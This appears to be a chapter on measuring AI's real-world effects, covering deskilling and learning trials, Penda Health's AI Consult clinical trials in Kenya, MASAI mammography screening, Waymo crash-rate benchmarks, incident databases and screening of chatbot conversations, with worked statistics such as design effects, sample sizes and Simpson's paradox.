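The *immediate effect* is the gain from using AI for the first time, here 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is what changes as doctors get used to it, 76 − 80 = −4 points. They may have started to ignore its warnings, for instance, or to accept its mistakes. Adding the two gives the *global effect* of 6 points, the difference between always having AI and never having it:

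global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between doctors who have just lost the AI and doctors who never had it. In this example it is 65 − 70 = −5 points, so the doctors who used the AI have become worse at working alone. A short trial would measure an effect close to the 10 and miss both the later decline and the loss of skill.

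Researchers can't observe all four histories in the same doctors, so Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning doctors to different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Switching the AI on and off from case to case, as in the Dane County bail trial, does not separate these effects, because the AI may already have changed the habits of the people who handle the cases without it.

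METR's experiments with programmers have the same weakness. Developers who normally rely on an agent may be slower without it than they were before they started using one. This would make AI look more helpful than it is compared with never having had it. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

Learning experiments can estimate the skilling effect by ending with a test taken without AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers, and a control group had only their books and notes.

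During practice, the pupils with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the later exam, taken without AI, the pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had received hints scored about the same as the control group. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both versions helped pupils learn.

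*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examines how adults talk to an assistant while learning. In two studies, 139 and 111 participants solved a puzzle from Connect Four or Othello with help from GPT-5.5, and then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that wrong advice would not affect the results.

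Participants who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). Participants also tended to do better later when the assistant explained the position, and worse when it simply named the next move.

These are correlations, because the participants chose how to talk to the assistant. People who think aloud may also be more interested in the puzzle, or better at it. The researchers excluded skilled players, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. To find out whether thinking aloud helps, they would have to ask a random half of the participants to do it. Bastani and colleagues did randomise the kind of help, so their results are stronger evidence that full answers can hold learners back.

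### Wellbeing and personal advice

Experiments on wellbeing usually rely on questionnaires, because there is no correct answer to check feelings against. In a 2025 trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o. Some asked it for advice about their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies and interests. Of those who received advice, 75% said they had followed it. But two to three weeks later, the advice group reported no greater wellbeing than the control group.

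The control group also had a conversation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the advice. A comparison with people who had no conversation would instead test whether talking to a chatbot about anything makes people feel better. The study suggests that people's willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of whether the advice helps them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

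The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Heavy use may not have been the cause, because the trial randomly assigned the type of conversation but let participants choose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The differences between the assigned groups were smaller and more mixed. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could not show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

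### Longer periods, other people and whole organisations

Four or eight weeks is long for a trial of AI, but people's careers, education and friendships change over longer periods. Researchers could follow people for longer, but they would need a control group willing to go without AI for years. METR struggled to find software developers willing to go without it for even half of their tasks. A longer study also makes it more likely that participants will share what they have learned, or that the model's developer will replace the model.

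Trials that randomise individuals also tend to miss how one person's use of AI affects other people. A programmer may finish sooner with AI but leave a colleague with more code to review, and the result doesn't include the colleague's extra hours. If the programmer shares useful AI-written templates with a colleague in the control group, the colleague's work improves too, and the measured effect shrinks. In the job applicant example, everything the AI users gained was lost by the other applicants. Researchers can catch some of these effects by randomising whole schools, clinics or teams instead of individuals.

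An organisation's gain from AI can also differ from the gains measured for individuals. Suppose programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI doubles the speed of programming. The project then takes 80% as long as before, so it goes only 1.25 times as fast. Meetings, approvals and waiting for computers may limit progress as much as programming does. An organisation could also gain more if it reorganised its work around AI, but a trial that changes only one person's tools would not measure that gain.

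METR could not use randomisation to study a whole company. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

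The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR had no equivalent company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

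## Trials inside institutions: one clinical tool measured from output to patient

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built an assistant called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. Researchers have measured what the assistant writes, how it affects clinicians' notes and decisions, and what happens to the patients. All the studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

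Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe independently, for everything from colds to chest pain, and often have no specialist to ask.

### What the assistant advised

In the first version of AI Consult, an officer clicked a button during the consultation and GPT-4o commented on the notes she had typed so far. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

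The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. It contained a hallucination in 50 cases (3.4%), often because GPT-4o had misread an abbreviation or a drug name. In one case it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), 37 of them serious.

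These figures measure output, and most are good. But officers did not change their notes in response to the advice in 917 cases (62%). The reviewers had safety concerns about the officers' original notes in 547 cases, and the advice led officers to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%).

Officers were therefore more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. An audit of the serious cases suggests a partial explanation. In most of them, GPT-4o had failed to flag a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but she usually has to change her mind to follow helpful advice.

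The review had no control group, and officers used the tool in only 47% of consultations, perhaps the harder ones. The review therefore can't show how the same patients would have fared without the tool.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 to check every consultation automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore, and a red warning stays on the screen until she acknowledges it. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025.

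Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the two groups of officers across nearly 40,000 visits. (They give the total as 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Errors were common, so these differences are large in absolute terms. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%.

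The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind tends to make a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't account for the result.

The raters saw only the notes, which is a more serious problem because AI Consult encourages officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two officers both ask about allergies but only one writes down the answer, her care looks better to the raters even though the patients received the same care. The difference in treatment errors was 13% when doctors rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may be learning to write notes that language models rate highly, because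 a language model checks their notes all day.

The effect also depended on management. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told officers how they ranked on resolving red warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the software and the campaign.

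Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered, and their answers were an uncertain guide to the quality of care. Patients whose officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with a prescription.

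### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test of whether patients benefit. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. It was a *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomly assigns groups of people rather than individuals. Each cluster was one clinical officer's patients. The researchers assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

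Randomising patients would have been simpler, but each officer would then have used the tool for some patients and not others. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a baby whom clinical officer Vyonne Njeri was treating for a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. If the next feverish baby had been in the control group, she would probably have listened to that baby's heart too, which would have hidden part of the tool's effect.

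The disadvantage of clusters is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per officer. ICC, the intracluster correlation, is 0 if the results of patients with the same officer are no more alike than those of any other patients, and 1 if they are identical. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. Even with such a small correlation, the 9,347 patients in the final analysis provided only about as much statistical information as 6,200 individually randomised patients would have.

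The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), published by the trial's sponsor, PATH, before the trial began, specified follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. The callers did not know which group a patient was in, and the researchers lost track of only about 1% of patients. Two family doctors then judged each reported event.

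| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| More appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| More comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The first three rows come from a panel's ratings of 2,000 consultations and clearly favour the tool. For treatment failure, an odds ratio below 1 also favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish any benefit to patients.

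### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

One likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. With only six or seven officers per clinic on average, chance can put most of a clinic's patients in one group. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the difference in raw rates partly reflects differences between clinics rather than the effect of the tool.

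An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

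The statistical model in the real trial compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. It also gives each officer her own baseline risk, so that one officer with an unusual number of failures doesn't influence the result too much. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

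The adjusted estimate, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide. But because the result changes direction after adjustment, it depends on the statistical model being roughly right, and with fewer than 200 failures in total there is little data to check that.

### How many patients a clear answer would need

The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect than the one it estimated. Agweyu and colleagues planned for the tool to halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

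n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

A 23% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.54%. The part in square brackets is then 0.0196 + 0.0152 = 0.0348, and the squared difference is 0.0046² = 0.0000212. Dividing 0.0348 by 0.0000212 and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 12,900 patients per group, whereas the trial analysed about 4,700.

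The same formula gives the following numbers for other outcomes:

| Change to detect | Patients per group | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halved, from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure down 23%, from 2.0% to 1.54% | 12,900 | 38,700 |
| Admission or death down 23%, from 0.37% | 71,000 | 212,000 |
| Treatment failure down 23% in sicker patients, from 10% to 7.7% | 2,400 | 7,200 |

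The required sample size depends mostly on the square of the difference to be detected, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample. If the true reduction is 23%, a trial the size of Agweyu and colleagues' had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval does rule out the 50% reduction they had hoped for, but only narrowly.

Agweyu and colleagues write that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that detecting "a meaningful difference" would take about 139,000 people, but the article doesn't give the size of that difference. Both figures are between the formula's totals for treatment failure (38,700) and for admission or death (212,000). The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and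 logistics.

A small benefit could still be worthwhile because the model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, as estimated in the adjusted analysis, Penda would pay about $8 in model fees for each failure prevented. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, although the researchers added this analysis after the trial.

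### Two readings of the same trial

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that better notes and treatment plans may eventually lead to better health, the chain from process to outcome that Donabedian described. If so, the trial was too small and too short to detect the benefit. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients would get better with little treatment, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes. Penda's standards of care were already relatively high, which left less room to improve.

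Officers in the trial also had no extra incentive to follow the advice, unlike those in the earlier rollout. The trial started four days after that rollout ended. If some officers in the control group had used the tool during the rollout, they may have kept the habits they learned, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

The trial offers some support for the sceptical reading that the tool mainly improves the notes. If the benefits take years to appear, they should come largely from treating conditions such as high blood pressure, which harm patients slowly. But officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. The estimated rates were slightly lower with the tool, though with wide margins of error.

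Stronger support comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different tool in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, which checked the notes against examinations and tests of the same patients. Between January and May 2025, community health workers examined patients and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

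The health workers reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about 1 percentage point lower in the revised plans, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

Academic doctors then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients and judged that the feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

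With the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and they missed just as many patients who had one of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

A likely explanation is that the model and the reviewers both rely on what the health worker wrote down. Suppose a health worker never asks a feverish patient about pain when urinating. The model can't use a symptom that isn't in the notes, and a reviewer may find the revised plan sensible, but a doctor who asks the patient about it sees that the plan is wrong. Missing symptoms can't be the whole explanation, because the model's advice closed only a small part of the gap even when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the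 symptoms the doctor had recorded.

The academic reviewers may also have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, for which the model recommended more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the clinic's doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the medicine.

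The Nigerian study weakens the argument that better-rated notes are evidence of better health. It doesn't prove that AI Consult has no effect on patients, because it used a different tool and less highly trained staff. The Kenyan trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

Three kinds of study could help decide between the two readings. The first is a larger trial with the same outcome, or one of similar size in patients who are more likely to get worse. If treatment failed for 10% of patients without the tool, about 7,200 patients would be enough to detect a 23% reduction. The second is to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of patients from both groups, as in Kano, and check the diagnoses. The third is to follow patients with high blood pressure or diabetes for a year or more and check whether their condition is under control. If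 a large enough trial found better notes but no improvement in treatment failure, diagnosis or disease control, the sceptics would be right.

### Breast screening: an outcome that researchers could count

Sweden's MASAI trial followed patients for much longer. It tested AI that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

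Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. Neither figure shows that women were better off. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who took part between April 2021 and December 2022. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

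MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is at least not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the AI passed narrowly. This result is useful because the method saves so much work. But ICT&health described it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which is an overstatement because the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). By the formula above, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to establish a reduction of that size.

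Although interval cancers are more than ten times rarer than treatment failures at Penda, they were measurable because screening looks for one disease and a cancer diagnosis is a much more definite event than an "unresolved symptom". Regular national screening also allowed the researchers to randomise more than 100,000 women individually and follow them for two years to see which cancers the radiologists had missed. AI Consult advises on hundreds of conditions, and no single event captures its effect on all of them.

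MASAI has limits too, since it covered one country and a single round of screening, and less experienced radiologists might get different results (AJMC, 2026). Counting interval cancers also doesn't show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer, though these cancers matter a great deal to the women who have them.

### What clinicians can do without the tool

Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on a tool like AI Consult could lose some of their skill. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In the study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after their clinics introduced it than before.

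A loss of skill could explain this result, but nobody randomised the doctors. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Clinics may also have changed how they chose which patients to examine without AI.

In the 2025 rollout of AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that officers learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. However, the officers knew the tool would check their notes, so they may have become better at writing notes that don't trigger warnings without becoming better at medicine.

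Penda could test this quite cheaply. AI Consult has a "shadow mode", which records the warnings it would have given without showing them to the officer. Penda used it in the rollout to monitor the officers who didn't have the tool. Penda could now switch a random half of its experienced users to shadow mode for a month and compare the warnings recorded for them with those recorded for officers who had never used the tool. To find out whether the patients were also better off, independent doctors would have to examine some of them.

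## Records from deployed systems: crashes, incidents and conversations

Penda's trial recorded fewer than 200 treatment failures. A system in everyday use can leave a much longer record, although nobody has assigned people to it at random. To learn from such a record, researchers divide the number of harmful events by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which those events occurred, such as miles driven or patients seen:

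rate = events ÷ exposure

They then compare this rate with a *benchmark*, the rate they would expect without the system.

### Waymo's crash record

The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same places is 3.77.

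Waymo's crashes = 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182

expected from human drivers = 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

Waymo's cars were in 182 crashes with injuries, 841 fewer than expected, a reduction of 82%. A count of 182 could easily vary by about 26 in either direction by chance, far too little to explain the gap. The published figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58.

The difference depends heavily on the type of crash:

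| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The company counts every crash regardless of fault, so this share includes crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analyzed striking and being struck separately. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, that difference could be due to chance.

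Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the crash reports that companies had to file from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard, and many of the others were trivial. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

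### Disputes over the human benchmark

The unit of counting can also distort the comparison between human drivers and driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with another vehicle has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if the human rate were given as one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

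Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for the unreported crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

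The choice of area can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and weights each part of the city by how much its cars drive there. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but they also left out many of Waymo's minor crashes. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues calculate 76%. They found a reduction of only 35% in all crashes worth reporting, with or without injuries.

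Both analyses exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Neither could adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage don't include it.

Waymo chose its own benchmark, which is a reason for caution. But it publishes its data for others to check, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, although they had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

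People also disagree on a more basic question, which is which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car safe. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi would want to know how often taxi drivers crash, but Waymo says nobody publishes suitable data. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones.

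Some driverless cars carry nobody, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). The figure was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its cars were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

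Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a 33% chance of also having none. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about 6, and Waymo's count would be significantly lower only if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries but does not yet report them separately.

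A lower crash rate also doesn't show how many crashes Waymo has prevented. Some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and its cars drive extra miles between passengers. At a rate 82% below the benchmark, 100 Waymo miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 average human miles. If fewer than 18 of those 100 miles replace human driving, total injury crashes go up. Miles that replace no human driving can only add crashes, so Waymo's figures don't support its claim that crashes would rise only if it increased total traffic by over 80%.

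### Crash records without mileage

No other company publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison. Without that data, it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Jang avoids the problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven cars, depending on which crashes Jang included. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Waymo's figures show a similar pattern, but shares can't replace rates, because the shares would stay the same if a company's cars began to have twice as many crashes of every kind.

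Crash reports can make driverless cars' crashes look more serious than they were, because companies often tow cars that can't restart by themselves, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, the share of reversing crashes was ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no driverless reversing crashes were left in the sample.

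Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless vehicle had struck the other, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Jang had instructed the model to go by the points of contact, and concludes that the companies' wording influenced its answers.

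### Incident databases

For most AI systems, companies do not have to file anything like a crash report. Researchers rely instead on collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on media reports and held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happens. In 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Engineers can learn from this case, without knowing the crash rate, that a car must check for someone underneath before it moves.

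A database of such cases can't show how often a harm happens or whether it is becoming more common, because the number of reports depends on three things at once:

reported incidents = exposure × rate of harm × share reported

Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 10,000 and the press covers a tenth of the cases. If the number of users doubles and the press starts to cover a fifth of the cases, reported incidents quadruple, although the risk to each user hasn't changed.

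California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays in media coverage made little difference. The database contained no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month.

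The database count stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more and more miles, which suggests that the rate per mile was falling. Without the mileage, nobody could have told whether the risk was falling or unchanged. Abraham and colleagues' estimate shows a fall, but it is not statistically significant.

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) are harder still to measure, because nobody knows how many of them people make. The researchers used the number of "stars" that GitHub users had given to eight popular deepfake tools as a stand-in for exposure. Stars measure interest among programmers and could easily rise or fall without any change in fraud.

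Readers may still take such counts as measurements. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale".

They propose that panels of experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established, much as health agencies classify an epidemic when case counts are poor. In a demonstration, they used the database to identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise left. This only weakly supports the method, because they already knew the industry's history.

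### Conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot has records of nearly all the chatbot's conversations with users. There are too many for people to read, so companies use a *classifier*, often another language model, to label conversations by topic or by signs of harm. The company can then calculate a rate by dividing the number of flagged conversations by the total number, which is the exposure and is known exactly.

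The main statistical difficulty is that serious harm is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a real sign of crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.1%, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of conversations correctly.

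In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI developed the definitions behind these figures with mental health clinicians, but cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the numbers considerably.

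ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Only 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, even counting implicit signs. Without a comparison group, none of these rates shows whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

For Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to screen about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a conspiracy theory.

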